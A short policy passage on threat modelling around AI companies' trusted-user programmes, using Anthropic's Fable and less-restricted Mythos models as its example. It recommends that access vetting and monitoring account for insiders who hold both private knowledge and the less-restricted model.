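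Threat models should pay particular attention to companies' programmes for trusted users. Anthropic, for example, offers everyone Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and lets organisations working in those fields apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This is sensible because defenders need capable tools, but the approved organisations are also likely to have laboratories, unpublished data or knowledge of undisclosed security flaws. A dishonest employee there could have both the private knowledge and the less restricted model. Anthropic should check what private information an applicant's staff can reach, as well as whether the organisation is legitimate, and monitor use most closely where staff have both that information and access to Mythos.
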